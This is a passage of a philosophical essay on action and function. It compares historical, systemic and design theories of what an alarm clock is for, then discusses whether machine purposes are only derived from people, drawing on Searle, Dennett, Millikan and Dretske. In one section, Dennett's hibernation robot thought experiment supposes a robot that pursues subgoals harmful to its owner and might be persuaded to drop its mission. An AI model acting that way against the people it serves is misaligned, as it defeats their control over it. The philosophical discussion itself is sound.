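The obvious reply is that the clock's parts must make the bell ring by working together in their usual way. Korsgaard can easily say this, because she identifies a thing's function with how it does what it does. It seems to me a better reply than the causal theorist has for the climber, since a drawing of the clock's works would show how the wheels move the hammer and would not include a lorry. But the reply still requires the ring to come about in the right way.

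It also does not exclude luck altogether. A clock might have a pendulum that is too long, which makes it lose five minutes a day, and another fault that makes it gain five. It would keep perfect time through its own mechanism until a repairer corrected one of the faults. I doubt there is a clear answer to whether the clock was working before the repair.

To count as a success, a thing must meet a standard, and not by luck. The climber and the stopped clock raise problems about luck. Neither case shows whether the standard came from a mind or from somewhere else, so they do less to settle the main dispute than either side might hope.

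### Control by the one who moves

Both sides seem to need some notion of control. Frankfurt thought control could be found well below the level of human reasons. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. If someone sweeps it along with a pencil, its legs may move too, but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt held that we draw the same contrast between what a person does and what merely happens to her. A theory that relies on deliberation, or on anything like the poisoner's motives, can't explain this contrast in the spider's case.

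Frankfurt did not think that every purposive movement is an action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but she isn't guiding them. Whether a movement is an action therefore depends on who or what guides it. Compensation for obstacles cannot show this by itself, because mechanisms compensate too. Grigore (2025) describes compensation as pursuing an outcome despite actual or possible obstacles, and gives the examples of a helmsman correcting a boat's course and an organism or mechanism returning to a set temperature.

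Kelley thinks Frankfurt never fully explained what makes guidance the agent's own. She proposes that an action is a movement the mover controls, and she sets three conditions for control. *The Guidance Theory of Action* also criticizes the existing versions of Frankfurt's theory, and favors starting from Anscombe instead.

- Aim: while the movement is going on, the mover represents it as something to be brought about. The representation must belong to the mover, and not just to some part of it.
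- Modal: the success is no accident. It would still have come about in slightly different circumstances, or the movement would have been different if the aim had been different.
- Explanatory: the aim helps to explain why the movement succeeded non-accidentally. The rest of the explanation must lie mostly in the mover's own body or mind, or in outside things that the mover is using as means.

A comparison of two basketball players shows why the modal condition has two versions. One can make a free throw when she is tired or the weather is cold, indoors or outdoors. The other can choose whether to drop the ball straight in or bounce it off the backboard, but only if conditions are exactly right. Kelley says that both have a good deal of control over their shots, but different kinds of control.

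Digestion shows why we need the explanatory condition. If your stomach gurgles and you form the aim of digesting your lunch, you will probably succeed, and not by accident, but your aim won't help to explain why. In the case of the mind-reading doctor, your intention does help to explain the kick. Kelley answers that you still didn't control it, because you weren't using the doctor. If you had known about him and had intended to kick by getting him to use his hammer, you and he would both have controlled the kick.

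Kelley is unusually untroubled by Davidson's climber. She describes him as intending to drop his partner, and she allows that he has a little control over the drop, because he would have become nervous and let go in a range of similar situations. She adds that this is not the kind of control that intentional action requires, and perhaps not enough for an action of any kind. I don't find this convincing. A more timid climber, who reliably lost his grip whenever the thought crossed his mind, would have more control by this measure, but letting go would seem no more his own doing. For readers who disagree with her, Kelley suggests requiring "the right sort of facts" about the mover's body and mind, but this is very close to what Davidson could not spell out.

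### Who controls an alarm clock?

An alarm clock set to eight meets the modal condition well, and better than the climber does. It will ring even if the room is cold or the bed is empty, and it would have rung at seven if someone had set it to seven. Most of the explanation for the ring also lies inside the clock, in its battery and mechanism.

The aim condition is the difficult one. A digital alarm clock stores the number 08:00, compares it with the current time, and rings when the two match. The stored number represents a time and helps cause the ring at that time, so it looks at least a little like an aim. Kelley considers a similar case, a heating and ventilation system. She leaves open whether it really has aims or we only talk as if it does, and whether any such aims would belong to the system or to the person who built it. The alarm clock's aim could also belong to the sleeper who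 set it. If it belongs only to the sleeper, the clock fails both the aim condition and the explanatory condition, which requires the mover's own aim to be part of the explanation.

The sleeper seems to meet all three conditions. She aims for the clock to ring at eight, it is no accident that it does, and she is using the clock as a means. So she controls the ringing, although for Kelley it isn't one of her actions, because a person's actions are changes in her own body or mind. (The aim has to be present while the bell is ringing, when she is asleep. Presumably it is, since people don't lose their plans overnight.)

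Suppose that she wakes at six, decides to take the day off, and forgets about the alarm. At eight, nobody is aiming for the clock to ring. But if it stays silent, something has still gone wrong with it, and a repairer would want to know what. So its standard can't depend on anyone having that aim at the time. Kelley can count a missed free throw as an action because the player was attempting one, but a silent alarm hasn't attempted anything. Kelley's theory explains when a success belongs to the thing that moved, but it was not designed to explain why silence at eight is a failure.

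The causal theorist can explain this by an earlier mental cause. The sleeper's desire to be up at eight, and her belief that the alarm would wake her, caused her to set it, and the ring was supposed to be the result of that action. In the same way, if a woman flips a switch and the bulb has burned out, we say that she failed to turn on the light, and we don't suppose that the bulb had a purpose of its own. It makes no difference if the sleeper changes her mind at six, because the clock is still set as she left it. If a clock has no user, the causal theorist can appeal to its maker's thoughts, and the same appeal works for the clock whose works have rusted solid.

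This is a considerable extension of Davidson's theory, which was about people's reasons for their own actions. Here the mental cause belongs to the clock's maker or user rather than to the clock, so the clock's purpose is derived. The explanation also requires a maker or user, which makes hearts a difficulty, since a heart can fail even though, on a Darwinian view, nobody made it for anything.

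## What gives a clock its function

An alarm clock rings when its wheels lift a small hammer and let it strike a bell. The hammer also dents the bell over time, and nothing about the brass itself makes the ringing the purpose and the dent damage. So if a movement gets its success condition from its place in an organised system, as Korsgaard and Fyfe claim, something must determine what the system and its parts are for.

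Some philosophers think a thing's function depends on its past, some on what it now contributes to a larger system, and some on what its makers and users have in mind. Many of them were thinking mainly of organs such as hearts and kidneys, so their theories are worth testing on clocks. In the examples that follow, it is eight in the morning.

- The standard clock came off a production line and works well. Its owner has set it for eight, and it rings.
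- The broken clock is the same model, and its owner has set it for eight too. Its hammer has snapped off, and it stays silent.
- The prototype is an inventor's attempt at a new kind of alarm, which should wake the sleeper by blowing cold air on her face. It has never blown any air, and it blows none now.
- The paperweight is a working clock of the standard model. Nobody has set it. Its owner keeps it on a pile of letters, and at eight a gust from the window scatters them.
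- The chance clock appeared when lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to leave an exact duplicate of the standard clock, with its pointer at eight. It rang every morning for a week, with nobody there to hear it. Then its hammer snapped off, and today it is silent.

### Why the part is there

In Larry Wright's account of functions from the 1970s, as Godfrey-Smith quotes it, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The hammer is in the clock because it rings the bell, and the ringing is a result of its being there. The dent is also a result of the hammer's being there, but the hammer isn't there because it makes a dent.

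The word "because" causes a problem for Wright's formula, since this morning's ring can't have put the hammer in the clock. Wright refused to replace "because it does Z" with "because earlier things like it did Z", and *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) objects that he never explains how what something does now could cause it to be there now. The broken clock is also a problem, because its hammer rings nothing, so on a strict reading of the formula ringing is not its function.

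Millikan's own theory is explicitly historical. Roughly, if a thing is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because of something they did, then doing that is its *proper function*. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which helped them survive and have children, and so there are hearts today. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a narrower theory for biology, on which a trait's function is the effect that natural selection selected it for. She argues that biologists need a notion of function that sets a norm, and that it has to refer to history. In a fuller statement that Buller quotes, the effect must have contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so have caused selection of the genes behind the trait. Fyfe's example is a jackrabbit's big ears, which are for keeping it cool even though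 no jackrabbit chose them.

Manufacturers copy clocks, which gives clocks an ancestry even though they don't reproduce. The factory still makes the standard model because earlier clocks of that model woke people up, so the function of each new one is to ring at the set time. The broken clock has the same ancestry as the standard clock and therefore the same function, which it has failed to perform.

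The main attraction of the historical theory is that it explains how a defective thing can still belong to its kind. A can opener that can't open cans is still a can opener, as Millikan points out, and theories that look only at what a thing can do now have trouble explaining why. Its resemblance to working can openers isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood can look very like an oar without being one. Nor can these theories rely on what things of that kind usually do, since quite possibly most mating displays fail to attract a mate. Being defective is also different from being a borderline member of a kind, since a monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book.

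Millikan also argues that normal conditions are hard to identify without looking at the past. When we say what a clock or a mouse would do, we mean under normal conditions. An alarm clock won't ring at the bottom of a pond, but nobody considers it defective for that. A mouse runs from a cat, but not if it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. Millikan thinks we have to refer to the conditions in which a mouse's dispositions helped its ancestors to survive. Average conditions wouldn't work, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the remaining mouse would be disposed mainly to explode under what had become the average conditions for mice.

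Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that historical theories can't allow for malfunction, and Sullivan-Bissett (2016) defends them against him in *Malfunction defended*. One way to see the problem is to ask what puts the broken clock in the same group as the standard one. If it is the feature that made earlier clocks worth copying, a hammer that can strike the bell, then the broken clock doesn't belong. If it is simply being a copy, the broken clock does belong, but the historical theorist then has to say how bad a copy can be. A clock whose hammer snapped off last night is an easy case, because it was a good copy when it left the factory. A lump of plastic that came off the line when the mould jammed is much harder, and the theorist may have to accept that there is no sharp answer.

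### What the part does now

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thinks it is a mistake to explain why a thing is there by its function, unless somebody put it there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that some single-celled animals use to pump out excess water. Freshwater species need it, but some marine species have one too, although their problem is too little water. The sac is almost certainly there in both because the animal's genes specify it. He says that selection can weed out bad genetic plans but can't alter a plan.

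A historical theorist can reply that weeding out is enough, because it explains why animals with this plan are around and others are not. She has an even better reply for clocks, because manufacturers do change their plans. If customers keep sleeping through the bell, the manufacturer may design a louder one for next year's model.

According to Cummins, scientists refer to functions to explain how a system does something. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker can do a simple task and the tasks come in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is the task we have to mention to explain what the line can do. More exactly, a part's function in a system is to do F, relative to an explanation of some capacity of that system, if the part can do F and the explanation correctly accounts for the capacity, in part by citing that ability.

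In an explanation of how the clock can ring at a set time, the hammer's function is to strike the bell. The clock as a whole has a function only if it is part of something larger, such as a household that gets its members to work on time.

The theory handles some cases that earlier theories could not. Ernest Nagel had tried to explain functions in terms of what a system needs. But someone with two healthy kidneys doesn't need the left one, and its function is still to clear waste from the blood. A function also doesn't have to help anything survive. Cummins says that if flying became a slight disadvantage to pigeons, we would still say that their wings function to let them fly.

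The broken clock is where the theory gives an answer that most people will reject. Cummins says explicitly that if a thing's function is to pump, it must be capable of pumping. The broken clock can't ring, so ringing is not its function, and it can't have failed at it. (He requires the ability to do something, not constant performance. A clock that misses one morning because of a speck of grit may still be able to ring. But nothing in his definition makes the missed morning a failure rather than an ability that the clock didn't exercise.)

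Cummins has a good defence, because he wanted to explain how systems do what they do, not to say what they ought to do. If a clock doesn't ring, there is no ringing to explain. In a footnote he allows that people sometimes say a thing's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent any, because they are thinking of what its designer intended. He sets this usage aside because brains and societies have no designers to ask, and because archaeologists may dig up a device without knowing what anyone used it for.

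Millikan interprets him in much the same way. On her reading, he explains what it is for something to *function as* a pump or a paperweight, which is different from having that as its purpose. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but they aren't for anything. Fyfe also accepts the defence.

The defence works for Cummins but not for Korsgaard. She holds that a thing's function is how it does what it does, and Fyfe reports that some commentators find this almost identical to Cummins's view. But she also wants the clock's organisation to supply a standard that the clock can fail to meet. If Cummins's functions don't supply standards, she needs something more, as the clock whose works have rusted solid shows.

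Other philosophers have tried to bring the two theories closer together. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that the usual malfunction objection to theories like Cummins's is deeply flawed, and that calling something dysfunctional can help explain how a system works. Repairers seem to reason in a similar way. They compare a silent clock with an account of how a working one rings, and look for the missing step to find out which part to replace. But they must already have decided to compare the silent clock with clocks that ring rather than with ornaments.

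Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, uses history to determine which capacity matters and Cummins's method to identify what each part contributed to it. On his view, a trait's proper functions are the ones it would have in a Cummins-style explanation of how its ancestral bearers survived and reproduced.

### What people meant it for

Artefacts seem much simpler to explain, because we can ask the people who made them. A sundial has a rod because the rod casts a shadow that shows the time. Cummins agrees that this explains why the rod is there, since somebody put it there for that reason. But he adds that the cause was at most the designer's *belief* that the rod would cast a shadow, not the shadow itself.

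A design theory can account for failure because beliefs can be false. The inventor of the cold-air alarm believed that it would wake people and built it for that purpose, so waking people is its function even though it has never worked. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin saying that the brake he has made for a train is a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet. She says the joke is that he calls it very good, while nobody objects to his calling it a brake.

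Wanting a thing to do something isn't enough to give it that function, however. A brick doesn't become an alarm clock, even a faulty one, because someone hopes it will ring at eight. In *Technical Functions*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artefact's function to a *use plan*, a series of steps by which someone can use the artefact to reach a goal. Anyone who ascribes the function must also have good grounds for thinking that the artefact can play its part in the plan. The plan for an alarm clock is to set it, put it within earshot and go to sleep. A brick has no sensible plan of this kind. Use plans also help to distinguish a user's mistake from a fault in the artefact. If the sleeper forgot to set the clock, she didn't follow the plan, so its silence at eight isn't a fault in the clock.

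The philosopher Beth Preston gives less weight to designers. She holds that an artefact gets its proper function when people keep reproducing it because earlier examples served some purpose, and that a designer's intention can't establish one by itself. On her view, the cold-air alarm does not yet have a proper function.

Millikan also looks to history, but she disagrees about prototypes. Her definition allows for *derived* proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. She thinks an intention has the proper function of bringing about what the person intends. The inventor intended to wake people with cold air, and her intention was supposed to achieve this by leading her to build a machine that would do it. So the machine has the derived proper function of waking people, even though nothing like it has ever done so.

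An object's maker and its owner may intend it for different purposes, as when someone uses an alarm clock as a paperweight. Cummins accepts that regular use can give an object a function, as when someone always uses the same block of wood as a doorstop. A design theorist should probably say that the clock has two functions, one from its manufacturer and one from its owner. If the letters under it blow away, it has failed as a paperweight, though it may still work properly as a clock.

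### The thump and the tick

A beating heart also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful. Any theory of function has to explain why the heart is for pumping and not for thumping. Historical theorists can say that hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped. On Cummins's theory the answer is less obvious, since the heart can do both and either ability could help explain something about the body. Critics call this the promiscuity objection. Fyfe gives stranger examples, such as how feathers contribute to a bird's capacity to die in a collision with a jumbo jet.

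Fyfe is only partly right that Cummins simply embraces this consequence. Cummins raised the example of the thump himself and tried to answer it. Someone could explain the "circulatory noise" of mammals by saying that each part of the circulation makes its own sound and that the heart supplies the beat. This explanation may be entirely true, but it has very little point, because it explains a noise as a combination of noises. For Cummins, talk of functions is more appropriate the simpler the parts' abilities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation has to be. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

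The same answer works for a clock's tick. The clock can tick because one of its parts ticks, and that is nearly the whole explanation. But some harmful effects are highly organised. A tumour may release chemicals that make blood vessels grow towards it, and the vessels feed it as it grows. A biologist would explain this in the way Cummins describes, so on his theory the tumour's parts have functions. He can accept this, since he doesn't claim that functions do anyone any good. But his theory treats a tumour's growth and a heart's pumping alike, so we can't use it alone to decide when a body has failed.

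Ticking also shows how historical theories of function differ from theories based on the maker's intentions. Suppose that one model sells far better than the rest because its loud tick helps people fall asleep. The manufacturer thinks customers like the clock's colour and keeps making it. Nobody at the factory intends the clock to tick loudly, so the tick is still a side effect according to a theory based on the maker's intentions. But the factory makes new copies because earlier ones ticked loudly, so the tick has become one of the clock's functions according to a historical theory. On that theory, a silent copy that told the time would be defective, even if the manufacturer didn't realise it.

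### Things without a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman has something in its chest that pumps blood just as Davidson's heart did. But it isn't a copy of any earlier heart, and nothing selected it, so on a historical theory of function, pumping blood isn't its function.

Fyfe regards this as a serious objection. Antelopes often leap into the air when they see a predator, which shows the predator that it has been seen. He thinks that if lightning created an antelope that leapt when it saw a lion, it would be trying to put the lion off just as much as any other antelope. So what matters is how the animal's parts and behaviour are organised now, not where it came from.

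Millikan had discussed a similar case, in which a duplicate of you suddenly appears beside you. She accepts that its heart isn't for circulating blood, and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function either. She compares such a heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. Her definition is meant to be like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, which identifies what underlies the ordinary signs of water. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has appeared without a history of the right kind. A body's organisation is therefore a very good sign that its parts have functions, but it doesn't give them those functions, just as turning litmus paper red is a good sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

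This also answers an older objection, that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without having heard of natural selection. People could recognise water before anyone knew its chemical composition. (Neander doesn't want to rely on this reply. She thinks that a historical theory can succeed as an analysis of the concept of function, and that Millikan was wrong to give up on conceptual analysis.)

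The comparison with fool's gold is not entirely convincing. A chemist can distinguish fool's gold from gold, but no test could distinguish Swampman's heart from Davidson's, and a surgeon would treat both the same way. Millikan has a better argument, that nothing about an accidental creature could count as defective. Suppose lightning produces someone who isn't a duplicate of anybody and has one leg slightly shorter than the other. It is hard to see what could settle whether the leg is defective or this is just how the creature walks. We feel sure that Swampman's heart could go wrong because we compare it with Davidson's, and we may feel sure that the chance clock could go wrong because we compare it with clocks from a factory.

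Swampman is no problem for Cummins's theory. As long as the chance clock worked, its parts contributed to its ringing exactly as the parts of a standard clock do, so they had the same functions. On a design theory, the chance clock has no function because nobody made it for anything, but it would gain one if someone took it home and began to rely on it. Cummins describes a similar case. When an ancient building collapsed, a piece of stone landed upright in a mosaic and happened to form a sundial, which local people then used for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, even though that isn't why it is there.

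### Has it failed, and at what?

| Clock | History | Present role | Design and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clock, rings | No | No | No |
| Broken clock, silent | Yes, at ringing | No. It can't ring, so ringing isn't its function | Yes, at ringing |
| Prototype, blows no air | Millikan: yes, at waking the sleeper. Preston: no, it has no proper function yet | No. It never could blow air | Yes, at waking the sleeper |
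| Paperweight, letters scatter | No. It isn't for holding letters, and nobody had set it to ring | No. It couldn't hold the letters in that wind | Yes, at holding the letters |
| Chance clock, now silent | No. It was never for ringing | No, though its hammer had a function until it snapped | No. Nobody meant it to ring |

There is no "yes" under "Present role" because, on Cummins's theory, a thing loses its function when it can no longer perform it. This isn't a problem if we want to explain how the standard clock rings, but to explain what is wrong with the broken one, we need to appeal to history or design to show that it should have rung.

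The owner who used the clock as a paperweight gave it a job that had nothing to do with why such clocks exist, so its function depends on whether we go by its history or its use. Millikan can say that the clock was only functioning as a paperweight. She can still say that the owner's act of putting the clock on the letters failed, because that act was supposed to keep them in place.

All three theories imply that the silent chance clock hasn't failed, but for different reasons. Korsgaard seems committed to disagreeing, at least if she thinks that a clock's organisation is enough to set its standard. Until the hammer broke, the chance clock was organised exactly like the standard clock. To say that it has failed, she would need to explain how a thing's own organisation can set a standard that still applies after the thing breaks. Fyfe looks for an explanation in living things that maintain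 themselves, but that would not apply to a clock.

### Where minds come back in

If a clock's function comes from design, its purpose comes from a mental cause, as the causal theorist said. Cummins uses Davidson's word when he says that a person's reason for putting a rod on a sundial "rationalizes" the action.

Neither the historical definition nor Cummins's definition mentions a mind, and neither needs one to apply to hearts. Clocks are less straightforward because people copy them. Customers bought the standard model because they wanted to wake up, and an engineer made the bell louder because he thought they were sleeping through it. Without these mental causes, there would be no history of clocks. But the loud tick can still acquire a function that no one at the factory intended, so a historical theory of clocks isn't just a theory about what designers intended.

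Millikan also explains the purposes of minds by history, and counts conscious intentions among the things that have proper functions. She thinks people resist this because they assume that they know what they intend simply by being conscious of it, and nobody is conscious of their evolutionary past. If Millikan is right, a prototype can get its purpose from its inventor's intention even though minds are not the ultimate source of purpose.

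Her view has a strange result if the inventor formed by chance in a swamp that morning and built the cold-air alarm in the afternoon. The inventor's intention would have no proper function, so she could pass none on to the machine, and when it blew no air at eight, it would not have failed at anything. A design theorist would say it had failed to do what she built it to do.

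## Whether a machine's purposes are only borrowed from people

A *derived purpose* is one that a thing has only because people designed it or use it for something. An alarm clock's purpose of waking the sleeper seems to be derived. If machines have only derived purposes, an alarm that doesn't ring has failed its user but has not fallen short of any standard of its own. The same would be true of far more complicated machines, because better engineering would only let people build in more elaborate purposes.

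### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The usual vocabulary for this dispute comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who compares three remarks in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". Someone who hasn't watered the lawn for a week says that the lawn is thirsty. A third person explains that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

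The thirsty person has *intrinsic* intentionality. Her thirst is directed at something because it involves a desire to drink, and that desire doesn't depend on how anyone uses or describes her. The French sentence has *derived* intentionality. It really means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, and the same letters could have meant something else or nothing. Maps and portraits also have derived intentionality. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality. The person who calls it thirsty does so because she would be thirsty in its situation, but the lawn wants nothing. Searle insists that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality.

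Searle treats the remarks that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that a carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture like the remark that a lawn is thirsty. He considers them harmless figures of speech that don't imply anything mental is going on. He would presumably say the same about "the clock is trying to wake you", even though people made the clock. But people use the clock's ring to tell them that it is eight o'clock, so the ring can mean that as literally as a French sentence means that someone is thirsty.

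Searle argues that dropping the distinction would make everything in the universe mental. If a thermostat literally perceives because it behaves as if it did, then a falling stone literally wants to reach the centre of the earth. He also quotes a pharmacology journal that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and credits it with making decisions. He thinks nobody believes that this "gut brain" decides things as a brain does.

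This is a good argument against the view that regular behaviour is enough for having a mind. It doesn't count against Korsgaard, who already distinguishes clocks from rolling rocks by whether they can fail. A gut can fail too, for example by moving food along too quickly to digest it. Guts and clocks can therefore go wrong even if all talk of their wanting or deciding is metaphorical. Searle's distinction concerns whether a thing has mental states, and leaves open why it is a failure when a clock stays silent or a gut moves food too quickly.

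### The coin machine in Panama

In 1987 Daniel Dennett published a reply to the idea of intrinsic intentionality. It grew out of a conversation with another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, about how a mind can get something wrong. Dennett suggested starting with a simple error, in which a vending machine accepts a slug, a worthless disc of the right size and weight. Fodor said the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett came to think this was their real disagreement.

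His machine takes American quarters. When it accepts one, it goes into an internal state he calls Q. Some slugs also put it into Q, and it occasionally rejects a genuine quarter. We call these mistakes, but the laws of physics explain why some slugs produce Q just as they explain why quarters do. The intentions of its designers, owners and users make the machine a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

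Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell the two coins apart. Either coin still puts the machine into the same physical state as before, but its new owner wants quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter is now an error.

According to Dennett, the machine correctly accepts its first quarter-balboa if the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect these coins, even if nobody has reset the counter that recorded ten years of quarters. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although it can acquire a new function as soon as someone sees how useful it is.

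Searle and Fodor could accept all of this about a vending machine, but they would not accept it about a person. Suppose somebody whisks Jones off to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but aren't. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? Believers in intrinsic intentionality think he must really have one belief or the other (or perhaps, after such a journey, neither), even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact to find, just as there is none inside the vending machine.

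### Asleep until 2401

Dennett next uses an example to question whether people are any different. In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and you can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Your descendants may not care enough to look after you. You could put the capsule in a fixed building with its own supplies of energy and water, but somebody might build a motorway through it. So you put it inside a giant robot that can find energy and move out of danger.

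Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will compete with their robots for fuel, and it should be able to work out when an alliance is worth the risk. It will set itself subsidiary goals, perhaps century-long projects you never imagined, and some of these may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission.

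Anyone who holds that artefacts can have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot. Dennett notes that the story closely resembles Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Our bodies and brains exist because they helped genes survive, much as the robot exists to help you survive. So if the robot's purposes are only derived, ours are derived in the same sense. On Dennett's view, a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

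But genes don't want anything, and calling them "selfish" is as-if language, like calling a lawn "thirsty". Dennett agrees. He says genes benefit from the design but don't do the designing, which he attributes to the long process of natural selection. That process has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. The title of Dennett's paper, *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, comes from a nineteenth-century critic who saw that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett considers this the theory's great achievement because it allows for purpose in a world of physics.

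### Whether natural selection can lend anything

An opponent can deny that natural selection can lend purposes, since it has no intentions or desires and therefore no purposes to pass on. French speakers, by contrast, can give a sentence a meaning because they mean something by it.

It also matters whether calling a purpose "derived" means that someone else caused it or that it serves someone else's plans. A girl's parents may have caused her love of swimming, but she isn't carrying out their plans when she swims. Similarly, natural selection can explain why people want food and company, but those wants still belong to the people who have them. Dennett himself says that our interests may diverge from those of our genes.

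This is a reasonable defence of human purposes, but it also applies to the robot. The robot looks for energy because its designer built it to, but it doesn't follow that the purpose is only hers, especially after the robot has spent a century making plans she never considered. Dennett's opponents therefore can't dismiss the robot's purposes just because somebody built it. They could say that its maker had a purpose in mind and natural selection did not. But then if an engineer built one robot and blind trial and error produced an identical one, only the second might own its purposes. It would be odd for that to depend only on whether anyone had intended what the robot did.

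Searle has a better reply, because his idea of intrinsic intentionality doesn't depend on origins. For him, a person's thirst is intrinsic because she actually feels thirsty, whatever made her able to. He can say that the robot's "planning" is only as-if, like a thermostat's "perceiving", and that the robot has no wants at all, not even borrowed ones. Comparing the robot's designer with natural selection doesn't refute this.

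Anyone who claims that a machine understands what it does would have to answer Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that people outside the room think he understands them. He concludes that a machine could likewise follow a program without understanding anything. *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), an essay in Quillette, uses the argument to distinguish the computation in current AI from human thought. Even if Searle is right, a machine may still have functions, as a heart does.

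Ruth Millikan objects to a different part of Dennett's argument. She agrees that purposes come from natural selection, but not that this makes them open to interpretation. Dennett thinks that if two accounts of what an organ is for are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them correct. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) replies that poor evidence about the past doesn't make the past itself indefinite. What selection favoured may be vague in places, but she thinks most natural purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits.

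Millikan also reverses Dennett's order of explanation. He thinks we find out what a thing was designed for by treating it as rational, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". She thinks this is safe only because we already assume some design. If the marks on one corner of a sheet of paper matched some streets in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible movements give us reason to expect more only if something has shaped the creature to behave sensibly. If she is right, our purposes can come from natural selection and still be as real as any other fact about our history, so calling them "borrowed" would mean little.

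### Connections that no engineer made

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that a machine doesn't think merely because people give meanings to its symbols, but he thought a system could acquire meanings of its own by learning. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quote his comparison with a candy recipe. A recipe that lists candy among the ingredients can't teach anyone what candy is, even if the candy belongs to somebody else. An explanation of thought has the same fault if it relies on how other people interpret the thinker.

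Dretske starts from *indication*, which needs no mind. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) give the example of a tree whose unusually wide fifth ring indicates that it grew well in its fifth year. Indication can't be mistaken because, as Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief*, one event indicates another only if it would not have happened without the other. So Dretske defines a *representation* as an indicator that has the function of indicating something. A representation can be wrong because a thing can fail to perform its function.

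By this definition, a thermostat contains a representation. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the furnace. The strip's curve indicates the temperature, but its function comes from the engineer, who wired it to the furnace for that reason.

To find a function that isn't borrowed from people, Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement from what explains why the system is set up to produce it. In Lockery and Stich's example, a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bent the strip in his thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. That is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever explains why he connected a thermostat to his garage door. Perhaps he wanted to cool the house or let the dog out, or perhaps he did it as a joke.

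A rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food. After enough rewards, the brain state causes the rat to press. The state gained this control because it indicated that the light was on, since otherwise pressing in response to it would not have been rewarded. Dretske says that in this way the state acquires the function of indicating the light, and so "a genuine meaning". This meaning helps to explain the rat's behaviour, as the strip's meaning helped to explain the thermostat's, but no engineer connected the rat's brain state to its behaviour.

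A psychologist arranged for the light and the food to go together, but she didn't connect the rat's brain state to its paw, and she doesn't need to know which state it is. A rat could learn much the same thing in a barn, where nobody had arranged anything.

This account does not restrict such meanings to animals. Dretske told Dennett that it was at least logically possible for an artefact to acquire intentionality of its own, but not to have it at the moment of creation. The survival robot would probably acquire some in its first years of service.

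It is less clear that the robot would acquire a purpose of its own in this way. Imagine a heating controller that varies when it lights the boiler and keeps whatever arrangement leaves the house warm at seven. After a winter, low readings from an outdoor sensor make it light the boiler early, although nobody programmed that connection. By Dretske's criterion, the readings now represent cold mornings, and this content is the controller's own. But the task is still the engineer's, because she decided that a warm house at seven would count as success.

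The criterion also faces objections as an account of content. Stich points out that the rat's brain state indicates many things besides the light, including that certain switches in the apparatus are closed and that pressing the lever will now produce food. He can't see how to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. The answer determines whether the rat is mistaken when the light comes on but the switch to the food dispenser sticks. It is mistaken if the state represents that food is available, but not if the state represents the light.

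Dennett and Fodor also object to the role Dretske gives to learning. Dretske needs a time when learning stops and the state's meaning is settled, because only then can the state misrepresent anything, and Fodor asks what would mark that time. Creatures also do purposive things they never learned, as when a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate beliefs, but Dennett replies that if learning can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do so over the history of a species.

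Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. Lockery and Stich are more favourable, finding that it fits what physiologists know about conditioning and could be useful in animal psychology, but is a poor model of human thought. Even if they are right, Dretske's theory could still be a reasonable account of a machine that learns.

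### What uses the sign

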